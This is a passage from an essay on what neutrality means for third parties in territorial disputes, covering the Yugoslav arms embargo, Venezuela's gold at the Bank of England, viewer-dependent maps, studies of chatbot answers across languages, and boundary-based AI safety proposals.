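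The critics therefore also have to assume that the right baseline is what would have happened if the third party had helped the rival. Raz's argument about baselines suggests that this assumption needs a defence, but the usual examples make that easy to overlook. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, used to say that a mouse won't appreciate your neutrality when an elephant is standing on its tail. The complaint is fair, but the example is persuasive largely because everyone already agrees that the elephant has no right to stand there. If a homeowner has caught a burglar by the sleeve, a passer-by who stays out of it also leaves the stronger grip in place, yet few people would accuse the passer-by of siding with the homeowner.

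### The existing distribution as a baseline

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism of the opposite baseline, which treats leaving things as they are as neutral. *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) discusses a 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to sixty hours' work a week. On Sunstein's reading, the Court treated the hours and wages that bakers got under existing property and contract law as natural, so only a law that changed them looked partisan. But the existing law was also the work of government. Courts enforced the contracts, and police removed trespassers from bakeries.

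The Court changed its baseline in 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women and said that a state without one was in effect subsidising employers who paid too little to live on. A minimum wage takes money from the employer if the baseline is what the market pays, but only ends a benefit to the employer if the baseline is a living wage.

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) the Court considered a Virginia law that made owners cut down infected red cedars near apple orchards. The cedars carried a fungus that was harmless to them but ruined apple trees. The Court said that if Virginia had done nothing and let the apple trees suffer, that would have been "none the less a choice".

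Sunstein's criticism shows that anyone who treats the existing distribution as the baseline has to defend it, just as someone who proposed a different baseline would. The existing distribution could still be just in some cases.

Defenders of abstention can reply that not helping someone is different from hindering them. If I don't pay for my neighbour's lawsuit, I haven't done the same thing as someone who pays the other side's lawyers. If not helping one side meant helping the other, anyone who joined neither A's army nor B's would be fighting for both. An abstainer may still deserve criticism, as a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer does, but for failing in a duty to help rather than for taking sides.

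I think this reply works for a bank that has never dealt with the territory, but Sunstein's criticism applies to many third parties that only seem to be doing nothing. New York's courts and police were helping to maintain the bakery owners' position. Similarly, a shipping company that keeps paying port fees to B "because it doesn't get involved in politics" is continuing a policy that gives B $10 million a year, so it isn't abstaining.

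### Who gains from another month?

Abstention can also hurt the possessor. The argument's first premise is that the possessor keeps gaining unless someone acts, but this is false if the possessor needs the third party's help to gain anything. A government may hold every building in the capital and still depend on a foreign bank to receive its export earnings, or on a foreign supplier for fuel for its power stations. If the bank and the supplier refuse to deal with either claimant, only the possessor loses a service.

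A practical test is to ask who gains from each further month of inaction. Inaction helps B if its rule becomes more secure while A's supporters drift away, but it helps A if B is running down its savings because no bank will handle its money. The answer may change during a dispute, since a possessor with six months' fuel in storage isn't affected by a supplier's refusal until the seventh month.

The test also depends on whether others will step in. If only one of ten banks offering the same service refuses B, B loses little more than the time it takes to open another account. If all ten refuse, each can truthfully call its own refusal abstention, but the combined effect on B is close to that of a blockade.

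The test doesn't show whether a third party should act. It also measures gains relative to today's situation, and A may reject that baseline. But a bank that knows which claimant gains from its inaction can at least stop telling the other that its inaction has no effect.

### The arms embargo on Yugoslavia

In September 1991, while Croatia was fighting the Yugoslav army for its independence, the UN Security Council unanimously banned weapons deliveries to Yugoslavia. The Yugoslav government supported the ban. As the country broke up, the ban continued to cover the whole area, including Bosnia and Herzegovina, which did not join the UN until eight months after the vote.

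The arms embargo applied equally to all sides, but the Yugoslav army, which Serbia increasingly controlled, already had most of the tanks and artillery. When it formally withdrew from Bosnia in May 1992, it left much of its equipment and tens of thousands of soldiers to the Bosnian Serb forces. The Bosnian government had few heavy weapons and could not legally buy more.

An arms embargo that applies equally to both sides can still help the better-armed one. Suppose one army has 100 guns, the other has 10, and each would import 50 if it could. Without an embargo they would have 150 and 60, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. With an embargo the ratio stays at 10 to 1, even though each side forgoes 50 guns. Like Montefiore's father, who hinders both children equally, the Council left the stronger side ahead. Bosnian Serb forces took around 70% of the country in the first months of the war, so it was fairly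 clear who gained from another month.

Governments that wanted to keep the embargo had serious arguments. More weapons would probably mean more fighting, and Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, warned of a "level killing field". Britain and France had peacekeepers escorting food convoys in Bosnia and expected to withdraw them if the embargo ended. The Bosnian Serbs might also have attacked harder before the new weapons arrived, and Russia might have armed the Serbs in response.

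These are reasons to accept an embargo that favours one side, but they don't make its effects equal. The argument about peacekeepers also lost much of its force in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica, a UN-declared safe area where Dutch peacekeepers were stationed. It's hard to say whether lifting the embargo in 1992 would have saved lives, because nobody knows how many weapons would have reached the Bosnian government or how its enemies would have reacted. Some weapons arrived despite the embargo, including Iranian ones that came through Croatia.

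A single country that declines to sell weapons to either side can reply that not helping differs from hindering, but the Security Council can't, because it also prohibited everyone else from selling them. In June 1993 six of the Council's fifteen members voted to exempt Bosnia from the embargo, and the other nine abstained. The proposal needed nine votes to pass, so the abstentions kept the ban in force.

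### Venezuela's gold since 2019

The Bank of England's refusal to act in the dispute over Venezuela's gold hurt the claimant that controlled the country. The Bank held the gold, and Maduro's government, which ran the ministries in Caracas, could not use it without the Bank's cooperation. Each month of refusal denied Maduro's government reserves it would ordinarily have controlled, while Guaidó's side lost nothing it had previously been able to spend.

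The British government had once tried to stay out of such disputes. In 1980 it announced that it would no longer formally recognise governments, partly because people took recognition for approval. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment, a minister called the recognition of Guaidó in 2019 a "case specific exception" to that policy. Even then, Britain continued its everyday diplomacy with Maduro's government. It kept its ambassador in Caracas, left Maduro's ambassador in place in London and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative.

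In 2023 the Court of Appeal decided that English courts should not accept the Venezuelan judgments against the Guaidó Board's appointment, a question the UK Supreme Court had left open. According to Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023), the court refused because those judgments treated Maduro as president when the British government had recognised Guaidó. By the time the board won on this point, the opposition's own legislature had voted to end the interim presidency of Guaidó, who had appointed the board.

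US forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and Delcy Rodríguez became interim president, but the gold stayed in London. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 5th January 2026* (2026), the British foreign secretary said Britain still did not recognise the Venezuelan government, because "it is important that we have the pressure in place" for a transition to democracy. She also said that the Bank of England made its own decisions. The Bank can therefore say that it was waiting for a court, but it relied on a policy of non-recognition that was meant to put pressure on one claimant.

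After two weeks of American-brokered talks, the Venezuelan government and opposition agreed in August to seek the gold together, according to Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York* reports that the Bank said in September that the parties would have to go to court, and that it could not act until a British court ruled on who had authority over the account. The article also reports that the British foreign office said it was not a party to the case.

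The two delegations told a visiting British minister, Chris Elmore, that they had agreed to accept the board in Caracas and wanted to use the gold for reconstruction after two earthquakes in June, according to Europa Press. The Bank still needs an order, but the disagreement that had stopped it from obeying either board has largely ended.

### How custody works

The Bank of England did more than refuse to act. It used a procedure that lawyers traditionally call interpleader, which lets someone holding a disputed asset hand the dispute to a court. It works like this:

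1. A holder that claims nothing for itself receives conflicting demands for the same asset. If it obeys the wrong claimant, it may have to pay the right one as well.
2. The holder asks a court to decide whose demand it should obey. English rules now call this a stakeholder application.
3. The court brings the rival claimants into the case and can halt any lawsuit against the holder.
4. The holder hands the asset to the court, or keeps it under the court's orders.
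5. The claimants argue with each other over who is entitled, and the holder mostly drops out.
6. The court names the winner, and the holder is safe from the loser if it obeys.

In the Bank's case, the judge made the members of both boards claimants and halted the lawsuit that the Maduro Board had brought in the central bank's name. The gold stayed in the Bank's vaults.

If the holder wants to get rid of the asset, or the asset needs managing, a court can appoint receivers, usually accountants, to look after it. Deutsche Bank owed Venezuela's central bank about $120 million from a gold contract and also received conflicting instructions. The UK Supreme Court records that Deutsche Bank applied for receivers in May 2019, a year before the Bank of England made its own application, and then paid the money to the receivers. The contract required disputes to be arbitrated in London, but the arbitration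 stalled too, because it was unclear who represented the central bank.

Receivers are especially useful for assets that would lose value if nobody acted. Two men each claimed to be chairman of Libya's sovereign wealth fund while it was suing the banks Goldman Sachs and Société Générale over investments made under Muammar Gaddafi. In 2015 the High Court in London appointed receivers to run both cases, and they could instruct lawyers before anyone decided which man was chairman. The fund lost to Goldman Sachs in 2016, but Société Générale settled the following year for €963 million. The High Court still had to decide who the chairman was, and when it did so in 2020 it relied on which Libyan government Britain recognised.

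Custody comes closest to neutrality of effect when neither claimant holds the asset, because neither has to give anything up. If one already holds it, a court must first take it away, which the possessor will regard as an early defeat.

### What custody costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. Venezuela's gold has been out of use since 2019. The Crimean museum pieces, sent to Amsterdam for an exhibition that opened in early 2014, didn't reach Kyiv until November 2023. A claimant that expects to win may be able to wait, but one that is running out of money may have to accept a bad settlement.

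The people for whom the claimants argue can't use the asset either. After the earthquakes in June 2026, thirty members of the British parliament signed a motion, UK Parliament's *Release of Venezuela's gold reserves held at the Bank of England* (2026), which mentions reports of more than 1,000 deaths. In July Rodríguez wrote to King Charles to ask for the gold, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela asks UK to release Bank of England gold for earthquake relief* (2026). Ruiz's *Caracas Says UK Official to Discuss Gold* (2026) puts the value of the 31 tonnes at about $3.6 billion, nearly twice what they were worth when the boards went to court, but that increase doesn't help people who needed shelter in June.

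Other assets do lose value in custody. The UN froze most of the Libyan fund's assets in 2011, and the Security Council did not let it reinvest idle cash until January 2025.

A third party that both sides trust can sometimes spend the money for them. In 2020 the Maduro Board proposed that the Bank sell some of the gold and send the proceeds to the UN Development Programme to buy pandemic supplies. This would have kept the money out of Maduro's hands, though he might have taken credit for the supplies. The Guaidó Board opposed the proposal.

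A custodian also gains power, because it can choose how to invest the asset, which bills to pay from it and whose requests to treat as urgent. In 2022 the United States moved $3.5 billion of the Afghan central bank's frozen reserves to a foundation in Switzerland. The Taliban chose none of the foundation's trustees, who were two Afghans, an American official and a Swiss official. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Financial Times reported in September that Venezuela's gold might move from London to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Rodríguez's government could borrow against it but not sell it immediately. IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* notes that the US Treasury has managed Venezuela's oil revenue in a similar way since Maduro's capture. Both Venezuelan sides may prefer this to leaving the gold in London, but it would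 give the United States a say in how Venezuela spends its own reserves.

Custody also works best with a court that both sides accept, since a claimant that distrusts the court will see the handover as a defeat. Both Venezuelan boards could take part in the London case, but it was heard there because the gold was there. The Guaidó Board accused the judges of Venezuela's highest court of corruption, so it would hardly have agreed to a hearing in Caracas. English judges follow the British government on whom to recognise, so the Maduro Board had to argue before a court that was bound to accept Guaidó as president.

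### What nobody can lock away

A third party can hold gold, money, paintings and land registers in storage, but police patrols and water supplies have to keep running. If a third party takes over a city's waterworks to stop either claimant from using them, someone still has to run the pumps that night, decide what residents pay and send a crew when a pipe bursts. Policing is even harder, because whoever does it has to arrest people under one claimant's laws or the other's.

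An international body can take charge of a territory, as the commission did in Schleswig before the votes of 1920. The UN governed East Timor between the end of Indonesian rule in 1999 and independence in 2002. But a body that passes laws, collects taxes and runs prisons is a government, and its decisions will affect the claimants' prospects. The Bosnian town of Brčko, which both halves of postwar Bosnia claimed, came under an international supervisor in 1997. Two years later an arbitration tribunal awarded it to both halves jointly, with a local government of its own. Until then, the supervisor had kept either side from taking control, which required the power to overrule local officials.

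A third party can sometimes pay the costs of a service and hold back the profit. Suppose $6 million of the shipping company's $10 million in annual port fees pays for dredging, lighthouses and wages, and the rest is profit for B. The company could pay B the $6 million and put the other $4 million in a custody account. The harbour would stay open, and B wouldn't profit from it while the dispute lasted. However, B could turn the company's ships away unless it paid in full, and the company would need reliable accounts to know that the harbour costs $6 million.

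### State B with and without the bank

Whether abstention helps B in the invented dispute depends on facts not yet specified. Suppose B spends $20 million a month administering the territory. In one version, B governs unaided and collects $30 million a month in local taxes. In another, local taxes bring in only $5 million, and B gets the other $25 million from mineral exports, whose buyers pay through a foreign bank that no other bank is willing to replace.

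The table shows B's monthly surplus or deficit, in millions of dollars. A receives nothing in any of these cases.

| Case | B's monthly balance | Added to custody each month |
|---|---:|---:|
| B governs unaided, and the bank refuses both claimants | +10 | 0 |
| B needs the bank, and the bank serves B | +10 | 0 |
| B needs the bank, and the bank refuses both claimants | −15 | 0 |
| B needs the bank, and the bank puts the export money in custody | −15 | 25 |
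| As above, but the custodian pays $15 million of B's bills | 0 | 10 |

If B governs unaided, it gains another $10 million and another month in power for each month the bank abstains. The critics are right about that, but the bank may have little to do with it. If B doesn't need a foreign bank, refusing to serve it changes nothing, and the bank could help A only by doing something different, such as lending it money for a war. The second premise of the critics' argument then looks much weaker.

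If B needs the bank, the same refusal leaves B $15 million short every month. Its savings of $45 million will cover the gap for three months, after which it must cut wages, borrow or bargain with A. Each month of waiting helps A even though A receives no money, so B can reasonably complain that the bank's "neutral" refusal has helped A considerably. The complaint is stronger if the bank has handled B's exports for twelve years and suddenly stops than if B is asking for the first time.

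Custody preserves $300 million a year for whoever turns out to be entitled to it, but B's deficit remains, and the residents may lose their clinics before B loses its soldiers. A custodian can prevent this by paying $15 million of B's bills, but must then decide which bills to pay. A will accept hospital wages but object to police wages, and B will reply that the hospital needs police to guard it.

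People C gets nothing in any of these cases, even if the minerals come from land where its ancestors lived. If the bank goes to court and names only A and B as claimants, C may go unheard there too, as it would at the International Court of Justice.

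## Giving each audience its own answer: maps and chatbots

Unlike a bank, which can release a deposit only once, a mapmaker can publish any number of maps. Third parties that deal only in information therefore have two more ways to avoid choosing between State A and State B. They can show each country's public the border it expects to see, or they can show everyone all the claims without ruling on any.

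### Maps that depend on the viewer

Google uses both methods. In August 2026 the US government changed "Lake Ontario" to "Lake America" in its register of place names. According to Google's *How GNIS' Lake Ontario/Lake America name change in the U.S. will appear* (2026), people using its maps in the United States see the new name, people in Canada still see the old one, and everyone else sees both. Google had announced the same rule for the Gulf of Mexico in January 2025, in a statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *Google Maps Will Rename Gulf of Mexico to ‘Gulf of America’* (2025).

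Google treats borders in much the same way. It draws disputed boundaries as a dashed grey line, but its local versions can differ. In 2014 Russian users saw an international border between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine, Ukrainian users saw a provincial one, and American users saw a dotted line, Boise State Public Radio (2014) reported. A Google product director later said "We remain neutral on issues of disputed regions and borders", and that local versions follow local legislation, according to Ubergizmo (2020).

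Companies that supply maps to other businesses let their customers choose which country's view of a border to show. HERE's *Respect geopolitical views* describes one setting that draws the border between India and Pakistan as India defines it and another that draws it as Pakistan does. Microsoft tells developers to choose the view that matches their users' location, or to let the software infer that location from the user's internet address.

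This policy is neutral in its treatment of A and B, since users in each country see the border their own country claims. But the people of A and B have the most reason to know that the border is disputed, and their maps may be the only ones that don't show the dispute.

Inside the disputed territory, the policy also raises the question the mapmaker was trying to avoid, because the software has to assign each person to a country before it can choose a version. If B runs the telephone network, all one million residents will probably get B's map, including the 440,000 who prefer A. People C gets no version of its own, because the settings go by country code.

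### The view for everyone else

A mapmaker still has to decide what to show people who live in neither country. By default, HERE's *Supported political views* offers "a neutral view as defined by HERE Geopolitical Board". It lists 23 disputes, including these:

| Place | Who holds it | HERE's default | Alternative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea | Russia | Part of Ukraine | Russia's |
| Golan Heights | Israel | Part of Israel | Syria's |
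| Western Sahara | Mostly Morocco | A country | Morocco's |
| Paracel Islands | China | A separate country | Vietnam's |

It's hard to find one rule that produces all of these defaults. Following the view of most UN members would make Crimea Ukrainian and the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, Syrian. Following effective control would make Crimea Russian and the Golan Heights Israeli. The Paracel Islands get their own country code, although China, Taiwan and Vietnam, which all claim them, agree that they aren't a country. The board may have good reasons for each decision, but without a published test nobody can check whether it has treated the claimants alike.

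The mapmaker could instead draw every claim without endorsing any. In September 2026 a UN map did this for Arunachal Pradesh, which India governs, and Aksai Chin, which China governs. It marked separate Indian and Chinese claim lines and still caused a row, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Map Sparks Row Over Arunachal, Aksai Chin Claim Lines* (2026). Governments often say that a place is theirs and undisputed. A map that shows two claim lines contradicts that position, even if it doesn't indicate which line is right.

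### What chatbots answer in different languages

Mapmakers localise their maps on purpose, but chatbots can give different audiences different answers without anyone deciding they should. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) began the systematic study of this effect in chatbots, using a list of 251 disputed territories and a set of questions about them in each claimant's language.

In February 2026, Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in both Chinese and English. They included "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?" Each answer either passed or failed. These are four of the results:

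| Model | Passes in Chinese | Passes in English | Questions with the same verdict in both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 | 10 |

By Ko's figures, 12 of the 17 models were inconsistent between the languages, though Ko reports 15. The 15 include every model that fell short of a perfect score, but three of those, including Qwen3 Max, got the same verdict in both languages on every question.

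Ten questions are also too few to show much about any one model. Only DeepSeek Chat's difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). The model passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. Ko's test uses an approximation that is unreliable with so few cases. If the model had been equally likely to pass each of those four questions in either language, all four would have gone the same way one time in eight, which is not very surprising.

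*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) draws on far more data. Three models rated their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times each in 112 languages, for 67,200 scores in total. The statements came in pairs, one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian. One pair set Russia's historical ties to Crimea against Ukraine's internationally recognised borders, so the models had to weigh two different grounds for claiming territory.

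Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The result can run from −100, the most pro-Ukrainian, to 100:

| Language | Balance |
|---|---:|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango | −27.31 |

The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. They tended to lean less towards Ukraine in the languages of countries where people view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries).

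A balance of zero would mean equal agreement with both sets of statements. That is appropriate only if both sets are equally well supported, so zero wouldn't necessarily be the neutral answer.

These results can be reconciled with an earlier paper, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), which found that switching between English, French, Russian and Chinese rarely changed a model's position. If language mostly affects how strongly a model favours one side, a study that records only which side it favours will find little change.

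### Policy or accident

These differences could come from the training data, later training, or filters a company has added. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, distinguish between bias that comes from a model's training and bias that the language of the question triggers. They tested five models on questions in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. On factual questions, such as the name of "your country", the answers mostly followed the language of the question. On four East Asian disputes, including two over islands, the model's training mattered more than the language.

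Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have reached the models through their training texts, but did not trace any there. There may be a more ordinary explanation, as with Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. There is little Sango text to train on, and a model that handles a question poorly may give scores nearer the middle, which would make its answers look less pro-Ukrainian even without propaganda.

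One of Ko's several explanations for the answers about Taiwan, which Ko didn't test, is that many websites copy an international list of country codes that calls the island "Taiwan, Province of China", and models may learn the phrase from them. If so, a list that programmers adopted to fill in booking forms has affected how models answer questions about sovereignty.

Some differences are deliberate. Qwen3 Max returned error messages to several of Ko's questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?", which suggests that a filter blocked them. Ko also suspects that developers tuned Chinese models to promote Beijing's position abroad. Ko's evidence is that these models did worse in English than in Chinese, but that was true of only three of the six. One did slightly better in English, and two scored zero in both languages.

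The distinction matters because a company can publish and defend a deliberate policy, and a user who dislikes it can ask for a different setting. An accidental difference follows no stated rule. It also matches answers to people poorly, because language is an unreliable guide to allegiance. A Ukrainian who writes in Russian may get a less pro-Ukrainian answer than a neighbour who writes in Ukrainian.

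*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary questions about laws and public services, where the language of the question affected which country's system the answer assumed. It proposes that chatbots ask which country the user means instead of guessing, or label the answer with the country it applies to. This works well for someone in Lisbon or Shanghai, but a resident of the disputed territory who is asked "Which country are you in?" may reasonably wonder how the chatbot will use the reply.

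### Does the Taiwan benchmark take a side?

To pass Ko's test, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. It also had to avoid evasion and phrases such as "province of China" and "One China principle". A chatbot that said "Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing claims it under its One China principle" would therefore fail for using the second phrase. Ko also observes that Western models described Beijing's perspective more often when asked in Chinese, and treats this as contamination. So the scoring presupposes an answer to the dispute, and it can penalise a chatbot for reporting both claims.

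Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, defends this standard partly by pointing out that Taiwan's government has ruled the island since 1949. This argument from effective control is a good one for "Who governs Taiwan?" But the benchmark also includes the question of which country Taiwan belongs to, which is about title. A scorer who followed majority recognition might have marked some of these answers differently, since most states recognise Beijing and not Taipei.

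General-knowledge tests can have the same problem. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that its answer key assigned a cape in Crimea to Ukraine and one of the Spratly Islands to Vietnam. It dropped the question about the island, which China and the Philippines also claim.

A test of consistency alone wouldn't need an answer key, because it would only check whether a model gives Chinese and English speakers the same answer. But GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 Max would then both get full marks, although one passed every question and the other failed them all. Such a test can show that a company treats its audiences alike, but not that its answer is true or fair to both claimants.

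Ko therefore multiplies each model's consistency by its lower score, which makes the result depend on the disputed answer key again. I think the two figures should be reported separately. Even Ko's consistency figure depends on the key, because it compares the verdicts on the answers. If a model refuses a question in Chinese and repeats Beijing's position when asked in English, both responses fail and count as consistent. Bilingual readers could instead judge whether the responses make the same claims.

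### Swapping the countries

Another kind of test keeps the language fixed and changes the countries. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 5,600 pairs of prompts in English. In one version, Country A commits a violation of international law against Country B, and in the other the names are reversed. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries. Another model then scored, from 0 to 15, how unevenly they had treated the two versions.

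All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about fictional or uncontested ones, with average gaps ranging from 0.50 to 2.11 points. China and Taiwan had the highest score, 5.33, followed by Russia and Ukraine with 5.24, while Greece and Turkey had 3.13. Some of the unevenness came from models rejecting the scenario. One Qwen model did so for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension.

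This comes close to measuring neutrality of treatment, and the researchers didn't have to say who owns what. But they had to assume that swapping the names leaves the legal question unchanged. That is reasonable for France and Germany, but the crime of aggression concerns force by one state against another, so someone who believes that Taiwan is part of China has a reason to analyse the two versions differently. The overall finding holds without the pairs involving contested statehood, though the figure for China and Taiwan may partly reflect disagreement over Taiwan's status.

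### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues start from Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight techniques for approximating it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system and one to all the systems that people use. Suppose someone asks who is entitled to govern the territory that A, B and C all claim:

| Technique | What users get |
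|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer |
| Avoidance | "The territory has a million residents." |
| Reasonable pluralism | The claims of A, B and C, with the reasons for each |
| Output transparency | "A, going by recognition at the UN, a test that favours A." |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer for users in A and in B |
| Reflective neutrality | "A" for A's supporters and "B" for B's |
| System transparency | Any answer, with a published account of the system's leanings |
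| Neutrality through diversity | Different answers from different companies' systems |

Google's rule for the lake combines two of these. Americans and Canadians get reflective neutrality, and everyone else gets something like reasonable pluralism.

Uniform neutrality requires a chatbot to give roughly the same answer to a question whatever it knows about the user. But a chatbot that tells everyone "B is entitled" to the territory meets this condition while taking B's side. Under reflective neutrality, each user gets an answer that suits their views, so two people arguing about the territory can each cite the same chatbot as an authority.

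A chatbot that tries to avoid taking sides can still do so by accident. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that, when asked how much a government should spend on schools, states what the government spends now and so seems to endorse that figure. Likewise, "B governs the territory" is true, but A's supporters may hear it as approval.

Reasonable pluralism seems the most promising approach to a territorial dispute, but someone has to decide which claims are reasonable. A could call a claim based on an invasion unreasonable, and B could say the same of a claim by a people with no government. Fisher and colleagues also warn that presenting opposing views equally can give a weak one too much credit.

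A chatbot can reduce this problem by saying which claimant each rule favours. For example, it could say that 110 states recognise A and 15 recognise B, that B has governed for twelve years, and that C lived there before either of them. Each statement is true regardless of who has the better claim. The chatbot still has to put one statement first, and it may leave out a fact that one side thinks decisive.

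### Equal approval from both sides

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, has published a proposal that lets the two sides judge the answer. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, calls it "maximum equal approval". It works like this:

1. Write several answers to a controversial question.
2. Ask people on each side whether each answer fairly represents their view, among others.
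3. Look for answers that the same percentage of each side approves.
4. Choose the one with the highest percentage.

A developer could then train a model to predict these approval rates instead of running a new survey for every question. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which aims for articles that the main parties to a dispute accept as accurate accounts of their views.

This gives a kind of neutrality by acceptance, although people accept only the description of the dispute, not a decision about who wins. Nobody has to decide first whose claim is valid. Stray suggests that on a very bitter question, even the best answer might win approval from only 20% of each side.

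The result depends on who counts as a side. Suppose a survey about the invented dispute produced these approval rates:

| Answer | A's supporters | B's supporters | People C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "A is entitled and B is an occupier" | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| "B governs, though A objects" | 30% | 75% | 4% |
| A's and B's claims in detail | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| All three claims, more briefly | 45% | 45% | 45% |

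If A and B are the only sides, the third answer wins with 60%. If C also counts, the fourth wins with 45%. The survey can't settle whether C counts, just as a plebiscite can't determine who may vote in it. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people, and thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. That leaves room for C, but some disputes have more claimants than that.

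Approval rates will rarely be exactly equal, so a developer might score each answer by its lowest approval rate. People could also answer strategically. B's supporters, for example, could say that any answer mentioning C misrepresents them. If their approval of the fourth answer fell to 5%, the third would win again, because its lowest rate is 8%. Splitting B's supporters into several groups wouldn't multiply their weight as it would in a lottery, but every group that counts as a side can keep an answer's score low.

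Stray uses the example of Nagorno-Karabakh, about which chatbots have given different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani. He thinks all users should get the same answer. But nearly all the Armenians who lived there fled in 2023, so a survey of present residents would miss them. Armenia's government has since accepted Azerbaijan's sovereignty over the territory, and many of those who fled may not agree that it speaks for them. A developer would have to decide whether the Armenian side is the government in Yerevan, Armenians in general or the displaced.

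### When only one answer can take effect

Both proposals concern what people read. A map can show two borders, but its driving directions must follow one road and pass through one checkpoint. In November 2026, Lighthouse Reports' *Google’s Palestine Blindspot* alleged that Google Maps serves Israeli settlers in the West Bank ahead of Palestinians. Drawing the boundary as a dashed line would not help a Palestinian driver if the route ran along a road that only settlers may use.

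The shipping company in the invented dispute could tell its customers in A that the port belongs to A, and its customers in B that it belongs to B. But each payment of port fees still has to go to a particular account. If it goes to B, A's government receives nothing, even though customers in A were told that the port belongs to A. An AI system that makes the payment itself would also have to choose an account.

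Separate answers don't settle permits or deliveries either. A chatbot can summarize both governments' planning rules well for a charity that wants to build a clinic, but if A grants permission and B refuses it, the charity still has to either build the clinic or not. Vaccines for the clinic have to enter the territory through a particular customs post, where the officer will want one government's form.

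## Boundary constraints in AI when the boundary is disputed

AI systems that act, for example by paying fees or opening valves, need limits on what they may do to people. Some researchers think these limits could be based partly on boundary constraints, which are rules against intruding on what lies within another agent's boundary. With such rules, a system could leave people alone without first working out what they want. But it has to know where each boundary is, and State A and State B disagree about that.

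### Critch's boundaries and davidad's plan

The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the idea in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022). Critch defines a boundary as something that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings and isn't just a social norm or opinion. The paper's examples include cell membranes, skin, the fence around a family's yard, computer firewalls and national borders.

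Critch first used boundaries to fill a gap in bargaining theory. Standard theories can predict what two parties will agree on only if given the "disagreement point", which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Boundaries help to determine this point, because a person with a secure home can always leave the talks and go home.

In a dispute over authority, the disagreement point is part of what the claimants disagree about. Suppose B makes a surplus of $10 million a month from the territory, and a peace deal would raise that to $16 million by reopening trade. If the two states can divide the money as they like, the mathematician John Nash's solution gives each its fallback plus half of what the deal adds. In millions of dollars a month:

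| If the talks fail | A's share of a deal | B's share of a deal |
|---|---:|---:|
| B keeps the surplus | 3 | 13 |
| A gets the original $10 million | 13 | 3 |
| Neither gets anything | 8 | 8 |

Critch proposes choosing the fallback by asking what already protects each party. A strong physical boundary takes priority. If there is none, the fallback is a social convention that protects a boundary, and failing that, whatever the parties would have agreed to before they knew their positions. Critch doesn't apply these questions to a seized province, but the order matters there. B's soldiers are on the border, so the first question favours B, and the convention against taking territory by force, which favours A, comes second. One commenter objected that many national borders are arbitrary, and asked how the theory would identify the ones that don't deserve respect.

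David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who writes as davidad, wants to use boundaries as a safety rule. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad agrees with a summary of the plan as locating the important boundaries in the world and then protecting them. These are mainly the boundaries around humans, and to some degree those around animals, plants and perhaps nations. davidad also agrees that protecting them wouldn't be enough for safety, since people need clean air and water, which someone would have to specify separately.

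The plan is meant to be modest. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes davidad's hope that there is a list of violations that humans can understand, and that humanity would very likely survive if AI systems avoided nearly all of them. A system guided by such a list might prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but not cure cancer, because cancer develops inside a person's boundary.

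### Markov blankets and infiltration

To locate a boundary, software needs a definition it can apply to data. The usual candidate is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. Someone who knows the state of the blanket can't learn anything more about the inside by studying the outside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives the example of light, which affects a person's brain only through the eyes.

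Real boundaries leak. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch divides the boundary into senses, which the outside mostly controls, and actions, which the inside mostly controls. The leak inwards is called infiltration:

Infiltration = average over *t* of Mut(insideₜ₊₁, actionsₜ₊₁ ; outsideₜ | insideₜ, actionsₜ, sensesₜ)

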